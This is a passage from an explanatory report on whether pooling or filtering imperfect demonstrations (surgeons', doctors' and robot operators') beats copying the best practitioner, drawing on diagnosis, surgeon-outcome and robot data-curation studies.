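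This threshold shouldn't be applied to very reliable people. Suppose one person fails in 1 per cent of both kinds of case and two others fail in 12 per cent. Their average gap on Youden's index is 0.15, which is under the threshold, but even if their errors are independent, their vote fails in about 1.7 per cent of cases, more often than the best person alone. When the best person almost never fails, a small gap on the index can mean that the others fail many times as often. Similar accuracy is also not enough if people share errors, since three equally good doctors who always make the same mistakes gain nothing from voting.

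Other studies compare groups with the average individual, which is an easier standard to beat than the best member. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1,572 written cases that 2,069 doctors and medical students had tried to diagnose online. Individuals included the right diagnosis in their top three 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 85.6 per cent for the combined lists of nine people. Part of this gain could come from groups filling all three places when some individuals listed fewer diagnoses. But groups of nine were still ahead by about 20 percentage points when only first choices counted.

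In a smaller comparison of 166 cases, specialists in the relevant field were right 66 per cent of the time, and pairs of non-specialists 78 per cent. But individual non-specialists were right 64 per cent of the time, almost as often as the specialists, so this was a weak test of whether pooling can match expertise. *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* shows the limits of pooling weaker judges more clearly, because its groups of eight non-experts only matched the average expert.

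### Doctors and AI models

Demonstrators who learned in different ways should share fewer errors, and a doctor and a language model differ more than any two doctors do. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with the answers of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, yet adding one physician's answers improved every model's results.

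The improvement was possible because doctors and models missed different diagnoses. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists of five in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians listed it in about a third of those cases, and groups of five physicians in 55 to 65 per cent. The models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong. This suggests that a vote among models with similar training helps less than it would if their errors were independent. The five models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are much more accurate, so a physician would probably have fewer errors to correct.

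These gains depend on doctors and models answering separately. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who saw an AI's answer corrected 35 to 47 per cent of their wrong diagnoses, but they sometimes abandoned a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. If many demonstrators follow the same AI, they could all end up making its errors.

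### Demonstrators who trained together

Doctors who learned from the same teachers might also share mistakes. The studies of pooled diagnosis didn't test this, because none compared doctors who had trained together with doctors who had trained apart. The closest evidence comes from *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on AI-assisted teaching in which 336 medical trainees at a Chinese hospital were taught to recognise lung cancer. All attended the same lecture and then a workshop on ten cases, where half the trainees also saw an AI's markings and predictions. Each trainee then judged 30 scans, with or without the AI's help. The researchers calculated how accurate votes of three trainees would be within each group, and how accurate they would have been if the trainees' errors were independent.

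| AI assistance | One trainee | Vote of three | Vote of three if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| In training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| During diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Without AI, voting achieved only about a third of the gain expected if errors were independent. Learning from the AI's examples made individual trainees more accurate but widened the shortfall from 5.1 to 6.4 points. He and colleagues conclude that this training made the trainees' reasoning more alike. The change is small, and the tests overstate its significance because they treat thousands of simulated committees of the same trainees as separate evidence.

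Using the AI during diagnosis, by contrast, reduced the shortfall to 2.3 points. When the AI was wrong, the trainees rejected its answer about two-thirds of the time. So consulting the same AI doesn't necessarily make people's errors more alike, at least when they can examine the scan themselves.

Differences in difficulty between scans could also produce the shortfall without AI, so it doesn't prove that shared teaching causes shared errors. The researchers chose equal numbers of easy, medium and hard scans. Suppose trainees are right on 95 per cent of easy scans, 70 per cent of medium ones and 40 per cent of hard ones, and their errors on any given scan are independent. One trainee is then right 68 per cent of the time and a vote of three 71 per cent. If all scans were equally hard, the vote would be right 76 per cent of the time. These invented figures almost match the real ones. On the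 hard scans in this example, voting lowers accuracy from 40 to 35 per cent, and adding more trainees would lower it further.

If demonstrators share errors because they had the same teachers, a developer should benefit from recruiting at other hospitals. But if the cases themselves are misleading, those recruits will probably make the same errors.

### Tasks with scattered errors and tasks with shared ones

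Slips of attention or movement should be mostly scattered. A tired radiologist may overlook a spot, or an operator may close a robot's gripper too early, but a colleague has little reason to make the same mistake on the same case. Errors are also more scattered when a task has many possible answers. The list of medical terms that Zöller and colleagues used includes more than 83,000 disorders, so two doctors who are both wrong often name different diseases. When there are only two possible actions, though, any two people who are wrong have chosen the same one.

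People are more likely to share errors when a situation resembles a different one, when they follow the same mistaken rule, or when they lack the same information. Several operators who steer a robot through one camera may all misjudge the same distance. Chess players make shared errors as well as slips, although voting works fairly well in chess. Jiao and colleagues collected positions where a network imitating weak players already favoured the blunder. Lowering the temperature would make the network blunder more often in those positions.

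Surgeons probably make both kinds of mistake. A loose stitch or a small tear is usually a slip, and another surgeon's stitch in the same place would probably hold. Surgeons are more likely to make the same mistake in decisions such as which tube to cut, because inflammation that hides the anatomy from one surgeon hides it from others. They can also share a habit. The lowest-rated surgeons in the Michigan sleeve study, for example, left the staple line unreinforced. If that is a mistake, a policy that copied them would repeat it every time, however many of them it learned from.

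Voting removes scattered errors first, so the failures that remain are mostly shared. The diagnostic studies are weak evidence of how common shared errors are among very reliable people, because the doctors in them were often wrong. Voting can cut a group's failure rate from 30 to 20 per cent even if its members share many errors. But to beat a surgeon who fails in 1 per cent of cases, the majority must be wrong in less than 1 per cent.

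## Whether the most reliable practitioners can be identified

A developer who can't rely on a vote to beat the best surgeon could copy only that surgeon, or give that surgeon's recordings more weight. Both options require knowing who the best surgeon is. To identify them, the developer could compare each surgeon's patient outcomes, or use ratings from experts or software of how well each surgeon operates.

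### Death rates of individual surgeons

In 2013 the National Health Service in England began publishing death rates for individual surgeons. Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, calculated how likely these figures were to reveal a surgeon whose patients really did die more often. For colon cancer operations, the national death rate within 90 days was 3 per cent, and the median surgeon had 55 operations on record over three years. With that many operations, a surgeon whose true death rate was three times the national rate would be detected only about 20 per cent of the time. Detecting such a surgeon 90 per cent of the time would take more than 200 operations.

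The 20 per cent figure is low partly because the threshold is strict. It matches a rule that flags surgeons with seven or more deaths in 55 operations, a count an average surgeon would reach in about one of every 800 such records. A threshold of five deaths would detect the surgeon with the tripled death rate 56 per cent of the time. But the records covered 742 colon surgeons, and if all were average with 55 operations each, this threshold would wrongly flag about 18 of them.

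Surgeons are harder to judge by their death rates when the operation is safer. For hip replacement, where 0.4 per cent of patients died, a surgeon would have to perform over 500 operations a year for there to be an 80 per cent chance of detecting a death rate five times the average. The average surgeon had 48 on record. In thyroid and weight-loss surgery, fewer than one patient in 1,000 died, and a whole career would probably not be enough to reveal even a fivefold difference. Only one surgeon across all six types of operation had a result outside the acceptable range. Harrison and colleagues warn that an acceptable result is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance.

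A perfect record is also weak evidence that a surgeon is better than average. An average colon surgeon has a 19 per cent chance of having no deaths in 55 operations, so a developer who looked for surgeons with no deaths would find many average ones. Harrison and colleagues recommend judging individual surgeons by outcomes that are common and matter to patients, and analysing rare outcomes mainly by hospital.

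### Removing the worst and finding the best

The failure rates of A to E are closer to complication rates than to death rates, which makes them easier to compare. A common convention for such comparisons is 80 per cent power with a 5 per cent two-sided test, which has a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when there is none. *Assessing quality of hepato-pancreato-biliary surgery* uses the same convention to calculate how many operations a hospital must perform before its results can mark it as an outlier. If two demonstrators have failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed from each is roughly

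$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The numerator measures how much luck affects a single case. The denominator is the square of the difference, so small differences require very large samples. A slightly more exact version of the formula gives these figures:

| Demonstrators | Failure rates | Cases needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| A and E | 1% and 12% | about 80 |
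| A and D | 1% and 10% | about 100 |
| A and C | 1% and 5% | about 280 |
| A and B | 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| D and E | 10% and 12% | about 3,800 |

At the median colon surgeon's rate of 55 operations in three years, 2,300 operations would take about 125 years.

Removing the worst demonstrators is much easier than finding the best, because the developer can drop both D and E without knowing which is worse. Suppose the developer checks 100 cases from each person and drops anyone with six or more failures. This rule would drop E 98 per cent of the time, D 94 per cent, C 38 per cent, B less than 2 per cent and A almost never. Without D and E, the average failure rate falls from 6 to 2.7 per cent, two-thirds of the way to A's. But there is a 39 per cent chance that B would have no more failures than A in these checks, and a developer who copied B by mistake would get twice A's failure rate.

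### How much of a record is luck

Statisticians also use the word "reliability" for a property of a measure. As *Testing proposed quality measures for treatment of carpal tunnel syndrome* explains, it is how well the measure distinguishes real differences in quality in the presence of measurement error. This measurement reliability is different from how rarely a surgeon fails. If σ² is the variance of the surgeons' true complication rates, v is the variance that luck adds to a single case and n is the number of cases per surgeon, then

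$$\text{measurement reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + v/n}$$

*The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* (Rankin, Brand and Wiznia, 2020) describes a study by Quinn and colleagues of 2,724 surgeons at 51 Illinois hospitals. Over 30 months, the median measurement reliability of the surgeons' results was only about 0.1, on a scale where 0 means the recorded differences between surgeons are all luck and 1 means they are all real.

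With a figure this low, the best estimate of a surgeon's true rate is close to everyone's average:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average} + \text{measurement reliability} \times (\text{recorded rate} - \text{average})$$

Suppose the average complication rate is 6 per cent and one surgeon's recorded rate is 12 per cent. With a measurement reliability of 0.1, the best estimate of that surgeon's true rate is 6 + 0.1 × 6, or 6.6 per cent. For a surgeon with no complications on record, it is 5.4 per cent. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, and the model in the Illinois colectomy study used it.

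Surgeons can differ in skill even when measurement reliability is low. In Quinn and colleagues' study, differences between surgeons accounted for 0.7 to 7.4 per cent of the variation in patients' outcomes, depending on the outcome. By the standard conversion for this kind of model, 7.4 per cent means that a surgeon one standard deviation worse than average has about 1.7 times the average odds of a poor outcome. The records were also short, with half the surgeons having 17 operations or fewer. Raising measurement reliability from 0.1 to 0.5 takes nine times as many cases, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 takes 81 times as many. Because A to E differ so much, the measurement reliability of their records would be higher, at 0.37 after 17 cases each and 0.78 after 100.

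Longer records help identify the most reliable practitioners. In *Profiling Individual Surgeon Performance Using Information from a High-Quality Clinical Registry*, Hall, Huffman and colleagues (2015) analysed 197 surgeons who averaged about 200 operations each. They could identify surgeons with unusual rates of complications and infections, but not of deaths. Even the models with high overall measurement reliability did not produce reliable estimates for every surgeon.

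A ranking can be unstable even when measurement reliability is high. *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings* examined 28 hospital measures published by the US government, with a median reliability of 0.78. When the researchers divided hospitals into ten equal groups by performance, 70 per cent changed group between 2017 and 2018 on the median measure. With four groups, 43 per cent did. Some hospitals may really have improved or declined, but many were probably close to a boundary and crossed it by chance.

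A developer can still gain something from unreliable records by choosing a group of surgeons instead of one. The correlation between recorded and true rates is the square root of measurement reliability, so a reliability of 0.1 gives a correlation of 0.32. If true rates and luck both follow bell curves, the tenth of surgeons with the best records would have, on average, 32 per cent of the truly best tenth's advantage over the average surgeon. This assumes that all surgeons have the same number of cases. Otherwise, the best records will mostly belong to surgeons with few cases, who can easily avoid complications by luck. *Surgeon-Specific Reports in General Surgery* (2016) describes a method that reduces this problem by setting its benchmark from surgeons with both good results and many cases.

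### Surgeons who take the difficult patients

Examining more cases reduces the effect of luck on a practitioner's results, but not the effect of differences in how risky the cases are. Rankin and colleagues describe a study of six surgeons at one institution in which 83 per cent of deaths occurred among the quarter of patients at highest risk. One surgeon had significantly more high-risk patients than the others. The best surgeon can have the worst raw results if colleagues trust that surgeon with their most difficult patients.

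In an invented example, an average surgeon has complications in 3 per cent of routine cases and 12 per cent of difficult ones. A third of all cases are difficult, so the overall complication rate is 6 per cent. Surgeon P is better than average at both kinds of case and Surgeon Q is worse at both, but P mostly treats difficult cases.

| | Surgeon P | Surgeon Q |
|---|---|---|
| Complications in routine cases | 2% | 4% |
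| Complications in difficult cases | 10% | 15% |
| Share of patients who are difficult | 80% | 10% |
| Raw complication rate | 8.4% | 5.1% |
| Average surgeon's rate with the same patients | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| Risk-adjusted complication rate | 4.9% | 7.8% |

Risk adjustment divides a surgeon's raw rate by the rate an average surgeon would have had with the same patients, then multiplies the result by the overall average. Here it reverses the ranking. A developer who relied on raw rates would keep Q and drop P, the better surgeon. If the two had contributed the same number of recordings, the developer would lose eight-ninths of the pair's recordings of difficult cases, which may be the ones a robot most needs.

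The adjustment works here because the table records which patients are difficult. If the registry doesn't record what makes a patient difficult, such as scarring from an earlier operation, P will still look worse than Q after adjustment.

Judging surgeons by their results may also change which patients they accept. In a British survey that Rankin and colleagues cite, 87 per cent of heart surgeons believed that monitoring individual death rates had made surgeons avoid risky patients. It is less clear whether surgeons do avoid them. Early reports from New York suggested that hospitals there were sending high-risk heart patients to another state, but later, more comprehensive studies did not find this. In Britain, the number of operations for abdominal aneurysms rose after results began to be published, with no significant change in how ill the patients were.

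Differences between hospitals also make it harder to identify the best surgeons. Hall and colleagues found that adjusting for the hospital made surgeons at good hospitals look worse and those at poor hospitals look better. The adjustment is fair if a good hospital's results come from its nurses and intensive care. If they come from hiring the best surgeons, it hides the differences in skill that a developer wants to find. Data on surgeons who work at more than one hospital could help to separate the two explanations.

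### Expert ratings of recordings

Rating surgeons by watching them operate avoids the wait for rare complications. The earlier Michigan results suggest this can work for some operations, since peer ratings correlated with complications after gastric bypass. But *Artificial intelligence in the surgical management for colorectal cancer* describes agreement between observers on the standard rating scales as only moderate.

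The number of raters needed depends on that agreement. If one rater's scores have a measurement reliability of r, and the raters' errors are independent, the average of k raters has a measurement reliability of

$$\frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r}$$

When r is 0.5, two raters give a reliability of 0.67, four give 0.8 and nine give 0.9. When r is 0.3, it takes ten raters to reach 0.8. The number of raters varies widely in practice. Favazza and colleagues used at least two per video, while the Michigan bypass study used at least ten. In *Association Between Video-Derived Digital Operative Metrics and GEARS Scores in Robotic Surgery*, seven experts who had each performed more than 500 robotic operations scored every session. Having ten such experts each spend 15 minutes on each of 1,000 recordings would take 2,500 hours in total.

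Adding raters makes the score for one video more certain, but it can't show whether that video is typical of the surgeon. Raters can also share a preference for a style that makes no difference to patients, and the formula would count this as agreement about skill.

There is little evidence that ratings identify safer surgeons in gallbladder removal, the operation partly performed by the surgical robot described earlier. Mainwaring, Guidozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Objective technical skills assessment in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, reviewed 60 studies, 41 of which used human raters. None compared the scores with patients' outcomes. Most of the studies that reported which patients they included had routine cases, which give a surgeon fewer chances to show judgement. The reviewers concluded that no method was good enough to be a gold standard.

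Companies also offer cheaper ratings by trained people who are not surgeons. *Evaluating the evaluators* (Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues, 2025) tested one such service, C-SATS, on 70 videos of robotic gallbladder removals and hernia repairs by 48 surgeons. Out of 25 points, trainees averaged 20.21 for gallbladder removal and 20.45 for hernia repair, while practising surgeons averaged 20.25 and 20.46. The company reported that agreement between its raters was above 0.9 but did not release the data. Some measures of agreement can be high because raters give nearly everyone the same score.

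The scores did rise with the number of operations a surgeon had performed, with a correlation of 0.65 for gallbladder removal. But the trend came from surgeons with more than 50 operations, with no clear relationship among those with fewer. A few surgeons with very long careers may have produced much of the correlation. Crowd ratings have also done poorly in ureteroscopy, in which a surgeon passes a thin camera into the tube that drains the kidney. *RAUL* (2026) reports that in earlier work, crowd ratings correlated poorly with expert ratings, and manual review of the videos did not reliably distinguish experts.

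### Self-ratings and experience

Asking surgeons to rate themselves would be cheaper still, but it could select the wrong people. In *Evaluating the Impact of Surgeon Self-Awareness*, Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2020) compared 25 surgeons' ratings of their own sleeve gastrectomy videos with their peers' ratings, using a five-point scale. The six surgeons who overrated themselves most gave themselves about 1.6 times their peers' score. Peers rated these six 2.98 on average, and rated the six at the other end, who slightly underrated themselves, 3.79. These figures imply average self-ratings of roughly 4.7 and 3.6, so a developer who relied on self-ratings would prefer the group that peers considered weaker.

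This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a low peer rating raises the ratio whatever the surgeon's self-rating. The patients' results are more informative. After gastric bypass, a harder operation than the one in the videos, leaks occurred in 0.65 per cent of the patients of surgeons who overrated themselves and 0.27 per cent of the other surgeons' patients. The two groups had similar complication rates after sleeve gastrectomy and similar levels of experience.

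The number of operations a surgeon performs is easy to obtain and harder to exaggerate than a self-rating. It seems most useful for excluding surgeons with very little practice. In England, *Association between surgeon volume and patient outcomes after elective shoulder replacement surgery* found that patients were more likely to need a repeat operation if their surgeon averaged fewer than 10.4 shoulder replacements a year. But Matthews, Stringfellow and colleagues found an unclear and inconsistent relationship for repeat knee replacements in *Low confidence in the cumulative evidence*. *Volume–outcome relationship in anatomical and non-anatomical liver resections* reports that studies of liver surgery use inconsistent and arbitrary thresholds for a busy surgeon. A developer could reasonably require a minimum number of operations, but this evidence doesn't support treating the busiest surgeon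 as the best.

### Automated scoring

Software could score thousands of recordings that experts have no time to watch. Researchers usually report its accuracy as the AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen recording from the more skilled group a higher score than one from the less skilled group. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect scoring gives 1.

These figures can be misleading if the same surgeons appear in the training and test recordings, because the software can then give the right answer by recognising a surgeon's habits, without having learned anything about skill. *Fundamental kinematic indicators predict surgical expertise and clinical outcomes in robot-assisted surgery* (Ueki, Hara and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this effect, using recordings of 16 surgeons' hand movements as they rejoined the bladder and urethra in 98 prostate operations. The software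 had to distinguish surgeons certified to teach the procedure from the others.

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| All 25 measures of movement, surgeons also in the training data | 0.89 |
| All 25 measures, new surgeons | 0.57 |
| Three measures, new surgeons | 0.79 to 0.84 |

With all 25 measures, the software was little better than guessing on surgeons it had not been trained on. The simpler version did much better with three measures: the time taken, the variation in the right hand's speed and the frequency of peaks in the left hand's speed. Its result may somewhat overstate its accuracy, because the researchers appear to have chosen the three measures using data from all the surgeons. One surgeon also performed 16 of the 30 operations in the uncertified group.

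The certified surgeons were faster, but the study didn't show that they were safer. The join leaked in 4 of their 68 patients and in 1 of the other group's 30, far too few leaks to compare the groups. After three months, 46 per cent of the certified surgeons' patients no longer needed incontinence pads, compared with 23 per cent of the other patients, but after six months the figures were 58 and 53 per cent. Software that detects certified surgeons may therefore be detecting speed more than reliability.

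Some systems do well on new people when the task is simple. The system in *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment* (Rezaei, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reached 96.9 per cent accuracy on surgeons left out of the training data. The recordings showed standard exercises such as suturing and knot-tying, and the software only had to sort people into novices, intermediates and experts. In the running example, this is more like telling E from A than B from A.

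In *SurgSkill-Bench*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reported an AUC of up to 0.86 from video alone on 214 clips of simulated surgery. Their records of who made each clip were incomplete, so the same person could appear in both the training and test data. They caution that the result does not show how well the software would work on new people.

A new hospital is a harder test, because the cameras, patients and local habits can all differ. *A vision transformer for decoding surgeon activity from surgical videos* describes a system called SAIS, which was tested on unseen surgeons at two hospitals other than the one where it was trained. Its AUC at the two hospitals was 0.88 and 0.80 for needle handling, and 0.82 and 0.72 for needle driving. This is the most encouraging result for a developer with recordings from several hospitals, but the skills were narrow, and rating them would not show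 whether a surgeon was about to cut the wrong tube. According to *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills*, needle handling depends on how often the surgeon has to adjust their grip on the needle, and needle driving on how smoothly the needle goes through the tissue.

Performance can also fall sharply within one hospital. *Spatial-temporal attention for video-based assessment of intraoperative surgical skill* (Wan, Peven and colleagues, 2024) describes several systems trained on 99 videos of a step in cataract surgery. Their AUCs reached up to 0.88 on videos from the same collection, but ranged from 0.22 to 0.67 on 51 videos that the same institution recorded a few years later. At 0.22, the software usually ranked novices above experts. The later videos showed only trainees and were more than twice as long on average. Only five of them met the standard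 for an expert performance, so the figures are very uncertain, but none of the systems came close to its earlier result.

Tests this demanding are rare. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Surgery* found 37 studies of automated skill assessment and training. Only about five used real operations, and three reported tests at other or multiple centres. Mainwaring and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of AI, none of which compared the AI's scores with patients' outcomes.

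General-purpose AI models can score images without special training, but the results so far are modest. In *Vision-Capable LLMs in Microsurgery*, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored photographs of 200 arteries that surgeons had rejoined in chicken legs. One model matched the experts exactly 66 per cent of the time and the other 54 per cent. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Rate Wetlab Suturing Repeatably*, Mushtaq, Alsafi and Brady (2026) photographed stitching by five trainees before and after a course. The models' scores were consistent but did not reflect the trainees' improvement. Both studies used still photographs of finished work, and newer models that can follow a whole operation on video might do better.

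Even with better software, developers would still have to decide what it should learn to predict. Mainwaring and colleagues point out that many systems learn from human ratings and may inherit their faults. If experts rate a quick, smooth style highly even though it doesn't protect patients, the software will rate it highly too. Developers could train the software to predict complications instead, but they would then be relying on the same short and noisy records that make individual surgeons hard to judge. Pooling many surgeons' operations would help if certain visible errors, such as a badly placed clip, often led to complications whoever made them. The software could then look for those errors in each recording, and no one would first need to identify the best surgeon.

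## Whether bad demonstrations can be found and removed

A developer who can't tell which demonstrators are best can score each recording instead. This also accounts for variation in the quality of one person's recordings, since good operators sometimes make mistakes and poor ones sometimes do well. Most of the research is on robots. Some methods use only the movement, some measure how well the situation predicts the action, and others estimate how each recording affects the trained policy.

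### Smoothness and length of movement

Inexperienced operators tend to overshoot, correct themselves and wobble. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, try to detect this by treating the path of the robot's hand like a sound wave and splitting it into slow and fast oscillations. If X_k is the strength of oscillation k, a recording's score is the total power

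$$W = \sum_{k} |X_k|^2$$

and the developer discards the recordings with the highest totals.

They tested this spectral metric on the robomimic recordings and on Layman2, which contains recordings of 15 non-experts doing the same tasks. They trained policies on the better-scoring half of each dataset and compared them with policies from two slower methods, DemInf and CUPID, described below. The table averages success rates over two tasks and two kinds of input, object positions and camera images.

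| Recordings used | Robomimic | Layman2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90.5% | 25.3% |
| Best half by spectral metric | 93.5% | 55.0% |
| Best half by DemInf | 94.0% | 48.3% |
| Best half by CUPID | 87.8% | 18.8% |
| Best half by human quality labels | 93.3% | 50.0% |

Nearly all the benefit was on the non-experts' recordings. The spectral metric took about 10 seconds to score a dataset, compared with five hours for DemInf and six for CUPID. In another test, five older adults each recorded 15 to 20 demonstrations of a robot opening a microwave. A general-purpose robot model succeeded 15 per cent of the time after training on all of a person's recordings, and 38 per cent of the time after training on only the best-scoring 60 per cent of them.

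It is doubtful that the metric measures smoothness. If x_t is the hand's position at step t of a recording with T steps, a standard result called Parseval's theorem gives

$$\sum_{k} |X_k|^2 = T \sum_{t=1}^{T} |x_t|^2$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the order of the positions, so a smooth path and a jerky one through the same positions get the same score. If two recordings cover the same area and one lasts twice as long, it scores about four times as high. Unless the software corrects for duration, the metric mainly penalises slow recordings. That could still work well on these datasets, because weak operators are usually slow. Sojib and colleagues compared their metric with the distance the hand travelled and the jerkiness of its movement, but not with duration.

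They acknowledge that even an accurate measure of smoothness would miss a demonstration that fails smoothly. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (2026), an audit of such metrics, makes a similar distinction in its title.

### How well the situation predicts the action

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, examine actions together with the situations in which they occur. Their method, DemInf, uses a quantity called mutual information:

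$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S)$$

H(A) is the entropy, or variety, of actions across all situations, and H(A | S) is the variety that remains once the situation is known.

Suppose an object is on the left half the time and on the right half the time. If operators always reach towards it, their actions vary but are fully determined by the object's position, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible value here. If they reach left or right at random, it is 0. It is also 0 if they always reach left, because their actions don't depend on the object's position.

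Real recordings contain images and continuous movements, so DemInf first compresses each situation and each action into a short list of numbers. For each recorded moment, it finds the moments most similar in both situation and action. It then counts how many others are at least as similar in situation alone, and how many in action alone. A moment scores low if many others have a similar situation but few of those also have a similar action, because this means the action was hard to predict. A recording's score is the average over its moments.

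Averaging scores over each whole recording matters because even good operators' recordings score lowest around the grasp, where exactly when the gripper closes is hard to predict. A developer who removed low-scoring moments instead of whole recordings could remove the most important part of the task.

For policies trained on camera images, filtering by DemInf improved success on robomimic's can-moving task by over 10 per cent compared with using all the data. It was also the only method tested that did better than using all the data on Square, the nut-and-rod task. In a real-robot test, half the recordings contained deliberate mistakes, such as dropping an object. When the task was putting a pen in a cup, training on all the recordings still worked slightly better than filtering them, although 15 trials per policy are too few for a small difference to mean much.

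Predictable actions can be bad. Hejna and colleagues recommend removing pauses first, because a long pause is easy to predict. They also assume that every demonstration succeeds. Shared errors are predictable too. If C, D and E always make the same mistake in some unusual situation, DemInf would probably score their recordings of that situation higher than A's and B's, much as a plain vote would favor the mistake.

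### Effect on the trained policy

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, avoid defining a good recording in advance. They estimate how each one changes the policy's success rate:

1. Train a policy on all the recordings.
2. Run it on the task, for example 100 times in simulation or 25 times on a real robot.
3. Score each trial 1 for a success and −1 for a failure.
4. Estimate how much each recording contributed to the actions the policy took in each trial.
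5. Give each recording credit for the successes it contributed to and subtract its contribution to failures.
6. Drop the lowest-scoring recordings, or add the highest-scoring ones from a reserve, and train again.

The direct way to do the fourth step would be to retrain the policy without each recording in turn, which would take 300 training runs for 300 recordings. An influence function approximates the answer from a single trained policy. Each recorded moment pushes the network's parameters in some direction during training. If that push also makes an action in a trial more probable, the moment has a positive influence on the action. Let I_j(d) be the total influence of recording d on the actions in trial j, and R_j the score of that trial. With m trials, the recording's score is proportional to

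$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} R_j\, I_j(d)$$

For example, a recording with an influence of 3 on a successful trial and 5 on a failed one scores (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so the developer would consider dropping it.

CUPID's best-known result is on Transport, a robomimic task for two robot arms. A policy trained on fewer than a third of the 300 recordings did better than the standard policy of the same type, although it had less than a tenth as many parameters. The version of CUPID used here also penalised recordings with erratic influence scores. On a real robot, CUPID without this penalty improved success at tying a figure-of-eight knot by 38 per cent.

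Another experiment shows why the trials are useful. In 80 recordings, a person used the robot to slide a box under a shelf, and in another 40 the robot picked the box up and moved it first. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the box, which the camera couldn't detect, so that sliding became unreliable. The policy trained on all the recordings always slid the box and always failed. After curation with CUPID, the policy succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of trials. DemInf didn't solve the problem because it rated the more varied pick-up recordings lower in quality. The sliding demonstrations were performed well, so no measure of the operators' skill would have identified them as harmful.

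(An exact calculation would find almost no influence in this case, because a slight change to a policy that always slides the box would leave its success rate near zero. CUPID's approximations seem to have identified the recordings that resembled the failures anyway.)

CUPID also showed that the recordings with the highest human quality labels don't necessarily make the best training set. On robomimic, DemInf selected recordings with higher labels than CUPID did, but policies trained on CUPID's selections did as well or better. The benefit of filtering varied greatly by task. About 15 per cent of the recordings were enough for lifting a cube, while removing almost any recording hurt performance on the Square task.

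One reason may be that CUPID scores each recording separately, so it can keep several that help in the same way. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also favors recordings whose pattern of influence differs from that of recordings already chosen. When half the Square recordings were kept, the success rate was 14.2 percentage points higher with TUCO's selection than with CUPID's, and also higher than with all the data. Some of the earlier harm on Square therefore probably came from removing the wrong combination of recordings.

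CUPID's poor results in the tests by Sojib and colleagues are harder to explain. On Layman2, policies trained on the half of the data that CUPID chose did worse than policies trained on the full dataset. Influence scores are approximations and become noisy when there are few trials, so a good result on one dataset may not carry over to another.

Running a policy trained on unfiltered data can also be dangerous. *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) usually replaces the trials with a small set of demonstrations already known to be good. Its method, QoQ, estimates how much the policy's errors on the good demonstrations would fall if it learned from a given recorded moment. It counts only the reduction at the good moment that benefits most, so that an example of reaching for an object doesn't lose points for being irrelevant to lifting it. A recording's score is again the average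 over its moments.

In a simulated test, QoQ used ten good demonstrations to sort 100 successful and 100 failed recordings of moving a can. The resulting policy succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time, compared with 76.0 per cent for the best competing method. When a real robot picked up a banana, the success rates were 86.7 and 56.7 per cent. The competing methods selected data by its similarity to the good demonstrations. DemInf and CUPID were not among them.

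Finding failed attempts is easier than ranking successful ones, and a person or a sensor can often detect whether a can ended up in the right bin. In these tests, QoQ also kept exactly as many recordings as there were successes, a number that a developer without outcome labels wouldn't know.

### An audit with known faults

Researchers usually test each new method on different data, which makes the methods hard to compare. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, tested seven methods on the same recordings. In these, a scripted program controlled a simulated robot arm that picked up an object and carried it to a goal. Bedi introduced known faults into 40 per cent of the recordings. In one experiment the faults were mild, mainly shaky movement, with some recordings cut short. In the other, the gripper opened too early and dropped the object.

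Each method scored the recordings, and Bedi trained a policy for each method on 150 of the recordings it kept, so every policy had the same amount of data. The AUC measures how well a method separates good recordings from faulty ones, with 0.5 no better than guessing. The last two methods in the list examine the sequence of situations, either alongside the actions or instead of them.

| Recordings used | AUC, mild faults | Success, mild faults | AUC, early release | Success, early release |
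|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | 55.3% | – | 36.0% |
| Good ones only | – | 72.0% | – | 62.7% |
| Chosen by outlier detection | 0.97 | 71.3% | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Chosen by smoothness | 0.48 | 70.0% | 0.24 | 27.3% |
| Chosen by length | 0.63 | 56.7% | 0.50 | 38.7% |
| Chosen by a combined score | 0.00 | 56.0% | 0.29 | 32.0% |
| Chosen by variability of actions | 0.00 | 41.3% | 0.47 | 30.7% |
| Chosen by nearest neighbours | 0.87 | not reported | 0.86 | 48.0% |
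| Chosen by agreement with the average path | 0.53 | not reported | 0.76 | 37.3% |

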